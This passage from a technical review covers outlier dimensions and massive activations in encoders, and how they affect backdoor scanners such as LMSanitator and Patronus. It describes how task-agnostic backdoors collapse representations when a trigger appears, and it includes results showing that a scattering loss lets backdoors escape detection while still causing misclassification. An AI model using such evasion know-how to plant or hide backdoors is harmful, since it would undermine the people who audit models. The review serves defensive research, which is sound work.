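| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

A loss of 2.30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.53 corresponds to about 93 tokens. Removing 48 of RoBERTa's more than 100 million weights raises its equivalent number of tokens from about 7 to about 2,600.

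Zeroing weights in BERT-base did the most damage when the weights belonged to the same coordinate across layers. Their size does not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the model's 24 largest biases and the matching scales, regardless of position, the loss rose only to 3.42. Doing the same with the 24 largest scales raised it to 2.74.

Removing both coordinates also lowered the scores of BERT-base models that had already been fine-tuned, by 20.8 points on a sentiment test and 27.9 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Puccetti and colleagues repeated this over five fine-tuning runs, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4% on average. Removing two random coordinates left it at 84.5%. But when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the coordinates before fine-tuning, scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so fine-tuning can evidently compensate for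 most of their removal.

Timkey and van Schijndel seem to have found the opposite. They measured how much a model's word predictions changed when they set one coordinate to zero, and concluded that the coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity are not the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing them hardly changed the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT.

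Kovaleva and colleagues removed a coordinate from all layers at once, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed one from a single layer at a time, and only from the last four layers. Both studies tested XLNet. Removing its two most damaging coordinates from every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but removing the dominant coordinate from the last layer alone made almost no difference. The studies may have picked different coordinates, so the comparison is imperfect. However, Kovaleva and colleagues also found that removing BERT-base's outlier dimensions from the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, and that the loss grew as they included more of the earlier layers.

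Puccetti and colleagues removed each coordinate from one layer of BERT-base at a time. Removing coordinate 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6. For 308, the damage grew towards the end of the network but was smaller in the last layer, probably because no later layer uses its output. Both results suggest that the coordinates matter mainly as inputs to later layers, which would reconcile the two studies.

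Deleting the extreme coordinates inside the network would break the model, but deleting them from the final output vectors should do little harm because no later encoder layers use those vectors. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors from frozen models, with and without the extreme coordinates. Removing them changed the best accuracy on a sentiment task from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa, and the changes on two other tasks were similarly small. A defender who deletes these coordinates from a pretrained encoder's output vectors therefore loses little information about the text.

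### Position, word frequency and fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about where outlier dimensions come from. Luo and colleagues trace them to positional embeddings, the vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to the input to mark each token's position. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in almost all of these vectors from the fourth position on. In BERT, only the vector for the first position, where [CLS] stands, has the outlier. Luo and colleagues suggest that layer normalization spreads it to other tokens, because it applies the same scales and biases to every token.

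To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch, one with positional embeddings and one without. In the model with positional embeddings, a single coordinate had the largest value in 83% of vectors. They found no such coordinate in the other model, but that model could not use word order and learned very little. Its perplexity, the effective number of tokens it was choosing among, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with positional embeddings. The outliers may be missing because the model had no positional embeddings, or because it never became a good language model.

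There is also evidence that the outliers do not come from the input alone. Kovaleva and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero in all of BERT's input embeddings, including the positional ones, and later layers still produced extreme values in those coordinates.

Puccetti and colleagues favour word frequency as the explanation for outlier dimensions. In BERT-base, the values at outlier coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how often a token occurs in the pretraining text, at up to about 0.5. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Tokens with high values at these coordinates also tended to receive attention from most other tokens. When Puccetti and colleagues removed both coordinates, the usual concentration of attention on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation disappeared in the example they show.

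Puccetti and colleagues also trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. With the ordinary version, removing the worst outlier dimension lowered the MNLI score by 12.7 points. In the second version, they replaced about half of the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones, and the drop was only 2.4 points. This supports the frequency explanation, though they acknowledge that the altered text also produced a weaker model. The third version had only about a tenth as many [SEP] tokens, and the drop rose to 31.8 points, which is hard to explain if frequent separators were the main cause. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model depended more on its outlier because it had only one that mattered, while the ordinary model had two.

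Position and frequency may both contribute, and they are hard to separate because the first token of every text is also one of the most frequent. It is clearer that the outliers develop during training. In a BERT-medium model that Kovaleva and colleagues trained, they began to appear after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss started to fall. In a retrained BERT-base, Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the outliers began to damage the model after 80,000 steps, and that the damage grew until about one million. A clean encoder with little training may therefore lack the outliers that a defender would expect from the released BERT models.

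Fine-tuning changes the outlier dimensions again. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, define an outlier differently, as a coordinate whose variance across sentences is more than five times the average. A coordinate with the same huge value in every sentence would contribute the most to cosine similarity but would not count as an outlier here, because its variance is zero. Before fine-tuning, BERT had 2 outliers and RoBERTa had 4. Across fine-tuning runs on five tasks with four random seeds each, 62 different coordinates of BERT and 64 of RoBERTa were outliers at least once. The variance of BERT's top coordinate rose from 0.10 to 4.87 on average. Outliers from pretraining generally persisted, so fine-tuning mostly added new ones.

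Some of these coordinates nearly solve the task by themselves. Rudman and colleagues took the coordinate with the highest variance and labeled each text by whether that coordinate's value was above or below a cutoff. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% for the text generator GPT-2. It fell somewhat more for the encoder ALBERT, from 85.4% to 80.1%, and much more for BERT (83.6% to 69.4%) and RoBERTa (88.2% to 71.2%). But on a question-answering task, BERT's fifth-ranked coordinate came within 0.6% of the full model's accuracy.

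This limits the advice about deleting coordinates. An extreme coordinate carries little information about a text's meaning in a pretrained encoder, but it may separate the classes almost perfectly in a fine-tuned one. A clean fine-tuned model can thus have a single coordinate that takes one range of values for one group of texts and a different range for the rest.

### How massive activations arise

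Most research on massive activations concerns text generators, which place normalization differently from BERT. If h is a token's vector and F is an attention or feed-forward step, the two designs are

BERT: h ← norm(h + F(h))

most recent text generators: h ← h + F(norm(h))

The second design, called pre-norm, never rescales the running sum between layers, so a large value that one step adds remains until another step cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this process in the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward steps in total, the fourth step adds extreme values to a few tokens at a few coordinates. Steps 5 to 61 add amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The 62nd step then adds values of similar size and opposite sign to the extreme ones, which returns the vector to its normal range,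 so inspecting only the final output would miss the extreme values.

For an affected coordinate k, Sun and colleagues show that the output of the early feed-forward step is approximately

λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λₖ is a very large number. The output is huge only for tokens whose vectors align with s. Because the affected coordinates have almost the same s, they spike together and in nearly constant proportions.

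In the models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first. A text generator's tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text and can move it towards s each time. In BERT, [CLS] attends to the whole text, so this explanation does not carry over directly.

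BERT's normalization also limits how large a layer's output can be. Before the scale and bias are applied, no coordinate of a normalized 768-number vector can exceed √767, or about 27.7. The largest scale in layers 8 to 11 of BERT-base is 1.67, which caps the outputs there at about 47, well below the threshold of 100. Larger values could still occur inside a layer, before normalization. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT use the pre-norm design, so the findings on text generators are more likely to apply to their middle layers.

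Massive activations can cause a collapse that resembles the one a backdoor causes, even in a clean model with no trigger. When a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest, normalization shrinks the others to almost nothing. Sun and colleagues found that after normalization, different tokens with massive activations had nearly identical vectors, with cosines approaching 1.

Researchers still dispute whether models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that they arise because one running vector must serve as both working memory and the model's answer. Vemula built text generators with a separate, protected vector for the answer, and an outlier at a fixed coordinate appeared there as well. Its average magnitude was 7 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but it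 was more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function.

However, a third model in the same experiment normalized the vectors that attention compares, which reduced the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token. It predicted text about as well as the others. Such outliers may be useful when a model's design allows them, but a model can apparently work without large ones.

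Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training 7-billion-parameter models with different settings. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model, 12,275 without weight decay, 520 with an extra normalization after each step, and 92 in a variant that also changed how attention normalizes its input. All four models had a perplexity between 9.8 and 10.4, so models of almost equal quality can differ by a factor of 130 in their largest activation.

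McClendon and colleagues found that the largest activation in their small text generators first grew and then declined during training, and that its peak was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay. The outlier coordinates depended on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common, although each version's top three settled within the first 3% of training.

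## Representation collapse as a sign of a backdoor

In a backdoored encoder, a trigger moves each text's output vector far from its usual position (a shift) and brings the vectors of different texts to almost the same point (a concentration). A collapse consists of both changes.

Write f(x) for the output vector of text x, and x + t for the text with word t inserted. Wei and colleagues define the two parts by comparison with ordinary words and texts:

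- Shift: f(x + t) is much further from f(x + w) than f(x + w′) is, where t is a trigger and w and w′ are any two ordinary words.
- Concentration: f(x + t) and f(y + t) are much closer together than f(x) and f(y).

The attacker's training directly concentrates the vectors of triggered texts by pulling them all towards the same target vector. The shift occurs only because the target lies far from the clean vectors, as is usual for a pattern of +1 and −1 values chosen without regard to the encoder.

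Triggered texts can shift without concentrating, and vice versa. If a trigger added the same large vector to every text's vector, all the texts would shift, but the distances between them would stay the same. Their cosine similarity would still rise, because they would share a larger mean. If the backdoor's target were the average of the clean vectors, the texts would concentrate without shifting far.

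Zhao and colleagues measured both parts in BERT as average cosine similarities:

| Model | Two different clean texts | Two different texts with the same trigger | The same text with and without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Backdoored BERT | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The last column measures how much the inserted word shifts a text's vector. The vector hardly changes in the clean model, but in the backdoored model the new vector is almost at right angles to the old one. The middle column measures how concentrated the vectors are. Under the mean-plus-noise model, the share of the vectors' energy that varies between texts falls from about 31% to 1% when the backdoored model receives the trigger. On clean text, the two models have similar concentration (0.64 and 0.69), so a scanner has to find an input that causes the collapse.

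### Searching for the target vector

Earlier text scanners searched for the trigger words themselves, which works poorly on task-agnostic backdoors. Wei and colleagues ran PICCOLO, a leading scanner of this kind, 20 times on each of 12 backdoored encoders. The search converged in only 8 of the 240 runs, and never on a real trigger. Words are discrete, so a search cannot adjust them in small steps, and PICCOLO's workaround adds layers that make the search harder.

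Their own scanner, LMSanitator, searches for the target vector instead:

1. It makes two frozen copies of the suspect encoder and gives both the same clean sentences. In one copy, it inserts seven extra vectors at a random position among the word embeddings. These vectors, called a soft prompt, are the only thing it trains, and they need not correspond to any real word.
2. It adjusts the soft prompt to reduce two losses. The distance loss is the negative mean squared difference between the two copies' output vectors, so reducing it increases the shift. The diversity loss falls as the output vectors of a batch of 32 texts become more alike, so reducing it increases the concentration.
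3. It repeats the search from different starting embeddings, 30 times in the detection test. A third loss steers later searches away from output vectors that earlier ones have found.
4. It keeps an output vector as a candidate if the distance loss is low enough. It then discards candidates whose soft prompt contains values outside the range of the encoder's real word embeddings, and candidates whose diversity loss is still too high.
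5. If any candidate remains, it flags the encoder.

The diversity filter is necessary because clean encoders can also show a large shift. Wei and colleagues found that the search could push a clean model's output far from its usual position while the vectors of different texts remained diverse. When they varied the weights of the two losses, equal weights gave the fewest misses in all four architectures.

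The search needs restarts because it fails from most starting points. On a RoBERTa-large model with a single trigger, it succeeded about once in 20 attempts. If attempts were independent, 30 of them would find the trigger's target vector with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. In a separate test, LMSanitator detected 77% of RoBERTa-large models with one single-word trigger and 80% of those with one phrase trigger. These rates may be close to 79% partly by luck, since the one-in-20 figure seems to describe the search before Wei and colleagues improved it. But a missed backdoor can evidently mean that the search failed, even if the collapse is strong.

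The number of restarts affects the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Each restart is another chance to find a false candidate in a clean model, and a single surviving candidate is enough to flag the model.

### Errors on 960 models

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 clean and 480 backdoored models. It classified 92.8% correctly, with 29 false alarms and 40 misses. They ran it separately on the vectors at three kinds of token, because the attacks tie the trigger to different vectors. POR and NeuBA use [CLS], BToP uses the mask token, and POR-NER, a variant of POR for tasks that label each word, uses all ordinary tokens.

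| Architecture | False alarms at [CLS] | At the mask token | At ordinary tokens | Missed POR | Missed NeuBA | Missed BToP | Missed POR-NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 7/60 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 11/30 | 1/30 | 13/30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9/60 | 3/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| BERT-large | 8/60 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 5/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 |
| BERT-base | 0/60 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 |

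The table supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion that misses are more common on large models, but not their conclusion that false alarms are more common on base models. The large models account for 35 of the 40 misses, but they also have slightly more false alarms than the base models, 16 against 13. At [CLS], the counts are 15 and 9. All 13 false alarms on base models come from RoBERTa-base. BERT-base had none, so its results don't support the advice to use fewer restarts on small models.

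The position of the vector seems to matter more than model size. The false alarm rate was 10% at [CLS], about 3% at the mask token and under 1% at ordinary tokens. Clean encoders may be more prone to collapse at [CLS], but the test does not establish this, because Wei and colleagues did not examine the geometry of the models the scanner wrongly flagged.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. All the clean models for each architecture came from the same original checkpoint, fine-tuned with different datasets and random seeds. The 480 clean results therefore describe only four pretrained encoders. The backdoored sample excludes models whose attack training had not fully converged, so the detection rate applies to attacks that worked as intended.

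NeuBA accounts for 18 of the 20 misses at [CLS]. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also maps some clean sentences to a target vector, because it has no frozen reference copy to keep clean outputs in place. If so, the clean and triggered vectors would be closer together on average, and the distance loss would have a smaller shift to detect.

The scanner did better on two public NeuBA models from Hugging Face. With 1,000 restarts, it found 11 of their 12 target vectors. Across 42 other backdoored models, it found 239 of 252. It also found vectors that no attacker had planted, one of which closely matched the output for a text containing two triggers.

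### Searching for the trigger word

Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes an encoder's output vectors, so a list of target vectors soon goes out of date, while the trigger words stay the same. This is a serious problem for a defender who wants to filter the inputs of a fine-tuned model, but less of a problem for one who scans a checkpoint before fine-tuning it.

Their scanner, Patronus, therefore returns to searching for words, but it looks for several triggers at once. It starts with eight random candidates and inserts each one into a set of clean texts. Together with the unmodified texts, this gives nine groups. The search then looks for words that make the vectors within each group similar and the groups different from one another. For text i, the loss is

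Lᵢ = −average over p of log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

Here z is an output vector scaled to length 1, p runs over the other texts in the same group, and a runs over all texts other than i. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the vectors for texts with one candidate are close together and far from those for clean texts and texts with other candidates.

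The last condition requires different triggers to have well-separated target vectors, which neither part of a collapse requires. POR-1 meets this condition less well than POR-2 because its neighbouring targets are more alike (with six triggers, their cosine similarity is 0.6). Patronus still found all the single-token POR-1 triggers, but it found only 77% of the longer ones, compared with 84% for POR-2.

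To improve a candidate, Patronus calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the candidate's embedding. It then estimates how much the loss would change if another word w replaced the current word t:

estimated change = (e_w − e_t) · gradient

where e_w and e_t are the two words' embeddings. It tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best combinations. Because one word may consist of several tokens, Patronus has two modes. One searches the encoder's own vocabulary of tokens, and the other searches a list of 7,000 whole words.

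Patronus then checks each word it finds with two averages:

- S₁ is the cosine similarity between a text's vector with and without the word.
- S₂ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of different texts that contain the word.

The method counts a word as a trigger if S₁, which tests for shift, is below 0.4 and S₂, which tests for concentration, is above 0.9. On a mixture of ordinary words and real triggers, these thresholds classified 98.7% of words correctly. Accuracy stayed above 97% when Zhao and colleagues moved the first threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 or the second between 0.85 and 0.95. On GPT-Neo, a text generator, the original thresholds classified 95.3% of words correctly.

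The scores published for the clean BERT-base model are far from the thresholds. For the eight tokens the search proposed, S₁ was at least 0.88 and S₂ at most 0.74. The eight whole words were even further from the thresholds. In a BERT model backdoored with POR-1, by contrast, the trigger "ak" had an S₁ of about 0 and an S₂ of 0.9999.

Patronus missed one of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of the 15 clean ones. The clean set is more varied than LMSanitator's but much smaller. It has only one checkpoint for each encoder or related model in the study, so it cannot show how often different clean checkpoints of one architecture would be flagged.

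The detection rate also depends on using the right search mode. Patronus missed the backdoor when the attacker planted single-token triggers with POR and the scanner searched whole words, or the other way round. In one such case, all eight words it proposed had an S₁ above 0.96 and an S₂ below 0.73, much like words in a clean model, because the backdoor affected only words the search had not reached. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the results of both modes, which makes detection more reliable but also creates two chances for a false alarm on a clean model.

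Even when Patronus correctly flags a model as backdoored, it often identifies trigger words that the attacker didn't plant. In backdoored models, only 53% of the words it identified were planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the others to combinations of triggers, much like the unplanted vectors that LMSanitator found. Some may also be words whose embeddings are close to a trigger's. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that such tokens can activate the backdoor in add-ons for image generators.

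Zhao and colleagues also measured how many triggers each scanner found. Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of word-level ones, depending on the attack. LMSanitator found 90% to 93% and 61% to 76%, respectively. However, they had rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words, so these results are weak evidence about the original version, which searches with a soft prompt.

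### Backdoors that collapse less

A classification head assigns the same label to a whole region of vectors, so the vectors of triggered texts can be quite spread out as long as they all fall in the right region. But an attacker who does not know the task cannot know where the regions are, and a wider spread makes it more likely that some vectors fall outside the right region and receive a different label.

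Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding a loss that scatters the triggered texts. They trained 30 RoBERTa-base models with POR at each strength of the scattering loss and tested them on a four-class news task:

| Weight of scattering loss | Triggered texts misclassified | Triggered texts given the trigger's usual label | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
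| 6 | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| 7 | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 0% |

As scattering increases, the attacker loses control over the label before losing the ability to cause errors. At a weight of 6, the triggers still cause errors in 78% of texts, but they produce their usual label in only 38%, and LMSanitator misses half of the models. An attacker who wants to choose the label must therefore accept a strong collapse, while one who only wants to disrupt the classifier can sometimes avoid detection.

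Reducing the shift has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues added a loss that kept the distribution of triggered vectors close to that of clean ones. At one setting, 83% of triggered texts were still misclassified and LMSanitator detected 87% of the models. At a stronger setting, these figures fell to 40% and 60%. Zhao and colleagues trained backdoors with less shift or less concentration, but both kinds had low success rates. Backdoors with similar target vectors for different triggers remained effective under POR, but Patronus still found at least about 92% of the triggers.

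### Collapse in clean encoders

Even a clean encoder will collapse if its inputs change enough. For example, an image encoder will produce identical vectors if the same picture covers every photograph. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents DECREE, a scanner that looks for the smallest patch that raises the average cosine similarity between the images' vectors to 0.99. DECREE flags the encoder if this patch takes up less than about a tenth of the image. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

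DECREE cannot search for text triggers. It also had an easier baseline than a text scanner would, because different images had an average similarity of only 0.22 in a clean image encoder, compared with 0.64 for texts in BERT. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a more recent image scanner, uses changes in class predictions instead of collapse. It detected 94% of poisoned models but still raised some false alarms.

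There is direct evidence that a clean text encoder can look backdoored in a search for collapse. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, which match captions with images. It measured a different kind of similarity, between the vectors of all the tokens within one text. In a backdoored model, a trigger raised this similarity to about 0.8. The paper links the rise to a shift in the tokens' attention from mostly the start of the text to the trigger, which meant they all took in much the same information.

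AMDET, the scanner by Wang and colleagues, inserts one trainable vector after the start token and adjusts it to make the tokens of each text alike. The search also favors vectors that make the output differ from the text's original output and from a trusted model's output for the same input. When Wang and colleagues applied the search to OpenAI's original CLIP encoder, it found a vector that met the similarity and shift conditions. An image generator that received this vector produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the text. They call such a vector a natural backdoor feature and compare it to an adversarial perturbation, a small input change that exploits a weakness nobody planted.

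This vector did not have to match any real word, so the search was far less constrained than Patronus's. This difference may help explain why Patronus had no false alarms on its small clean set. LMSanitator's soft prompt also need not match real words, although the scanner discards prompts with values outside the normal range.

To tell natural features from planted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the solution. In backdoored models, the solution tends to lie at the bottom of a smooth bowl in the loss surface, while in clean models the surface is irregular. AMDET therefore flags a model only if at least 80% of the curvature values it samples are positive, as they would be in a bowl, and the vector also passes the tests for similarity and shift.

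When Wang and colleagues dropped the shift term and searched for similarity alone, AMDET still caught every backdoored CLIP model, but its precision (the share of flagged models that really had a backdoor) fell from 76% to 56%. If half of the test models were clean, as in their main experiment, the share of clean models it flagged rose from about 31% to 79%.

In the main experiment, on 1,800 clean and 1,800 backdoored models, precision was higher, but the errors differed sharply between architectures. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models in each comparison, the published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 13% for CLIP and LongCLIP and zero for SigLIP. However, the scanner detected only 79% of backdoored SigLIP models, compared with 91% for CLIP and 96% for LongCLIP. Wang and colleagues speculate that SigLIP's training objective spreads its vectors more widely, which makes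 a planted target harder to recover. If so, normal geometry would be affecting the scanner's errors, but they did not measure the spread.

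## How clean geometry imitates or hides collapse

LMSanitator and Patronus both treat a collapse as evidence of a backdoor. Written out in full, that inference needs five premises:

1. In a backdoored encoder, a trigger moves the vectors of different texts far away and brings them to nearly the same point.
2. The search can find the trigger, or some other input with the same effect.
3. Clean texts do not already lie close together.
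4. In a clean encoder, no input within the search's reach both moves the texts far and brings them together.
5. The similarity or distance that the scanner computes reflects most of the vector's coordinates.

The first premise is the most likely to hold, at least for the published attacks, because the attacker's training directly produces the collapse. Wei and colleagues confirmed the premise with POR triggers on six classification datasets.

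Whether the search succeeds depends partly on the geometry of the word embeddings. On RoBERTa-large, LMSanitator detected backdoors in 23 of 30 models (77%) with rare trigger words and 28 of 30 (93%) with more common ones. Wei and colleagues suspect that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so the search has to go further to reach them. With so few models, some of the gap may be chance. There was almost no gap on the other three architectures.

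The weakest premise is that clean texts lie apart. Average similarity in clean encoders ranges from about 0 to 0.98, and in most layers of RoBERTa the vectors at the first position are nearly identical regardless of the text. The premise about clean encoders and the search also has a known exception, the natural backdoor feature that Wang and colleagues found in the original CLIP text encoder. The last premise fails when one coordinate dominates the cosine similarity.

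### Texts that are already close

Patronus requires S₁, the similarity between a text with a given word and the same text without it, to be below 0.4, and S₂, the similarity between different texts containing that word, to be above 0.9. An encoder like RoBERTa-base, whose averaged token vectors have a mean cosine of 0.954, can meet the second condition with any word, or with no word added.

Zhao and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.64 for clean texts in one experiment and 0.88 in another, only 0.02 below the threshold. When they rewrote texts in a single style, such as that of the Bible, in the second experiment, the average rose to 0.99 with no trigger word present. The choice of sentences can therefore raise S₂ too, so a defender who tests an encoder on texts of one genre starts from a higher baseline than one who uses varied texts.

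The search stage of Patronus is less vulnerable to this problem than the final check. Its loss compares similarities within a group of texts to similarities between groups. Adding the same constant to every similarity multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss does not change. The final check uses fixed thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, so the same shift can change its result.

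In a strongly anisotropic encoder, then, S₁ has to prevent the false alarms. The mean-plus-noise model shows how well it can do so. Scale the vectors so that their average energy is 1. The shared mean then has energy A, the expected cosine of two clean texts, and the text-specific noise has energy 1 − A. An inserted word can change a vector in several ways:

| Effect of the inserted word | S₁ | S₂ |
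|---|---|---|
| Replaces the noise with unrelated noise | A | A |
| Reverses the noise | 2A − 1 | A |
| Adds the same new vector to every text | s | 1 − (1 − A)s² |
| Reverses the shared mean | 1 − 2A | A |

In the third row, s decreases as the added vector gets longer, and the formula assumes that this vector is orthogonal to the original ones.

The first two rows are reassuring because a word that changes only what is specific to each text would fail one of the two tests. If A is 0.954, reversing all the noise still leaves S₁ at about 0.91, so the word fails the shift test. The shared mean that makes clean texts look suspiciously close also limits how far such a word can move them. If A is 0.64, S₁ could fall to 0.28, but S₂ would stay at 0.64 and the word would fail the other test.

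The third row is less reassuring, because adding one vector to every text can raise S₂ without concentrating the texts. If the vector is long enough to lower S₁ to 0.4, S₂ becomes 1 − 0.16(1 − A), which is above 0.9 whenever A is above 0.375. Clean BERT, with A at 0.64, would reach 0.94. In most encoders, therefore, S₂ cannot distinguish a true collapse from a large shift that all texts share. It still excludes inputs that push each text in a different direction.

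The last row describes a clean encoder whose shared mean lies almost entirely in one outlier coordinate. If an input reversed the sign of that coordinate and left the other 767 unchanged, it would still pass both tests, with an S₁ of −0.91 and an S₂ of 0.954 in the RoBERTa example.

These are possible under a simple model, but ordinary words don't seem to produce anything close to them, since Patronus flagged none of the few clean models it tested, including RoBERTa. LMSanitator instead searches over trainable vectors, which can more easily produce a large shift.

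### The diversity filter in LMSanitator

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that LMSanitator's distance loss also falls in clean models. They observed that the distance loss falls first and the diversity loss falls mainly in the last two of the four passes through the data, so they left diversity to a later filter. If the search manages to shift a clean model, this filter is the main remaining protection against a false positive.

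The filter's threshold is −3.446 for batches of 32 texts. Wei and colleagues define the diversity loss as the negative Shannon entropy of the output vectors, computed for each coordinate across the batch. Entropy needs probabilities, though, and they do not specify how they turn a coordinate's values, some of them negative, into probabilities. The usual choice is a softmax. For values f₁ to f₃₂ of one coordinate, it gives

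p_b = exp(f_b) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₃₂))

If all 32 values are equal, every probability is 1/32 and the loss reaches its minimum, −ln 32, or about −3.466. The threshold lies just above this minimum, which suggests that the softmax reading is right. The advice to lower the threshold for larger batches also supports this reading, since the minimum for 64 texts would be −4.159. The reading is still an inference, and the calculations below depend on it.

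For a small spread, the loss for one coordinate is approximately

−ln 32 + σ²/2

where σ is the standard deviation of the coordinate's values across the batch. The threshold of −3.446 leaves room for σ²/2 to be about 0.02, so σ can be about 0.2. If the loss averages over coordinates, any batch with a typical spread below 0.2 passes, whether or not the encoder has a backdoor.

The table applies this to the detection settings that Wei and colleagues used. The shift threshold is the mean squared change per coordinate that a soft prompt must exceed. The last column gives the change needed to reach this threshold if only one coordinate changes, which is the square root of the product of the threshold and the number of coordinates.

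| Architecture | Shift threshold | Diversity threshold | Largest typical spread that passes | Change needed in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.2 | −3.446 | 0.20 | 12.4 |
| BERT-large | 0.2 | −3.446 | 0.20 | 14.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.5 | −3.449 | 0.18 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.1 | −3.446 | 0.20 | 10.1 |

Unlike a cosine, this filter is unaffected by the shared mean, because adding a constant to all a coordinate's values leaves the softmax unchanged. It also limits the influence of outliers. A coordinate's entropy cannot be negative, so one coordinate out of 768 can add at most 0.0045 to the average, less than a quarter of the available room.

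The weakness is that the filter measures spread in absolute units. A clean encoder passes without any soft prompt if the average variance of its coordinates is below about 0.04. If the coordinates have a mean square of q, their average variance is q(1 − A), which turns the condition into a minimum average similarity:

| Mean square of the coordinates (q) | Clean texts pass if their average similarity exceeds |
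|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |

Two encoders with the same anisotropy can therefore get opposite results because the vectors of one are longer. With an average similarity of 0.954, clean texts would pass as long as q was below about 0.86. A defender can check this by computing the diversity loss on clean sentences with no soft prompt. If the result is below the threshold, the filter provides no protection for that encoder.

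An outlier coordinate could then make clean geometry look like collapse. Suppose the ordinary coordinates barely vary between texts, and a soft prompt changes one very large coordinate by 20 in every text. The squared change would exceed all four shift thresholds but would hardly affect the diversity filter. The scan would flag the encoder even though nearly all of its coordinates were unchanged.

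Nobody has shown that LMSanitator's false alarms arise this way. The filter rejects some shifted candidates in clean models, so clean texts do not always pass, which is evidence against this explanation. However, RoBERTa-base needed the strictest thresholds of the four architectures and still had the most false alarms at [CLS]. A clean encoder whose vectors lie close together and move easily would produce that pattern.

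The thresholds may also have contributed. Wei and colleagues tuned them on models with BToP backdoors, which act on the vector at the mask token, but applied them to other positions as well. False alarms were rarer at the mask token than at [CLS]. If clean vectors at [CLS] have a smaller spread or larger outliers than those at the mask token, thresholds that suit the mask token could be too lenient at [CLS].

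### Matching the signs of a target vector

After a scan has found target vectors, LMSanitator can also monitor the inputs of a deployed model. It compares the signs of a text's output vector with those of a target vector, coordinate by coordinate, and treats the text as triggered if more than 80% match.

Size does not matter in this test. A coordinate of 180 and a coordinate of 0.1 each count once, so an outlier cannot dominate the result. To estimate how often a clean text would match by accident, Wei and colleagues assume that each of the d signs matches with probability p, independently of the others. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities of a false match:

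| Coordinates (d) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Wei and colleagues chose 0.75 because they found it to be the highest match probability any target could have. A target reaches it if each of its coordinates has the sign most common at that position among clean vectors. On average, a coordinate has that sign in 75% of clean texts.

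How well a target agrees with the signs of the clean mean therefore determines p. If a share a of the target's coordinates have the usual sign, the average match probability is

p = 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

If an attacker chooses a target pattern of +1s and −1s without regard to the encoder, it will match the usual sign at about half of the coordinates, so p is close to 0.5 and false matches are practically impossible. The figure of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ applies only if the target matches the usual sign at every coordinate.

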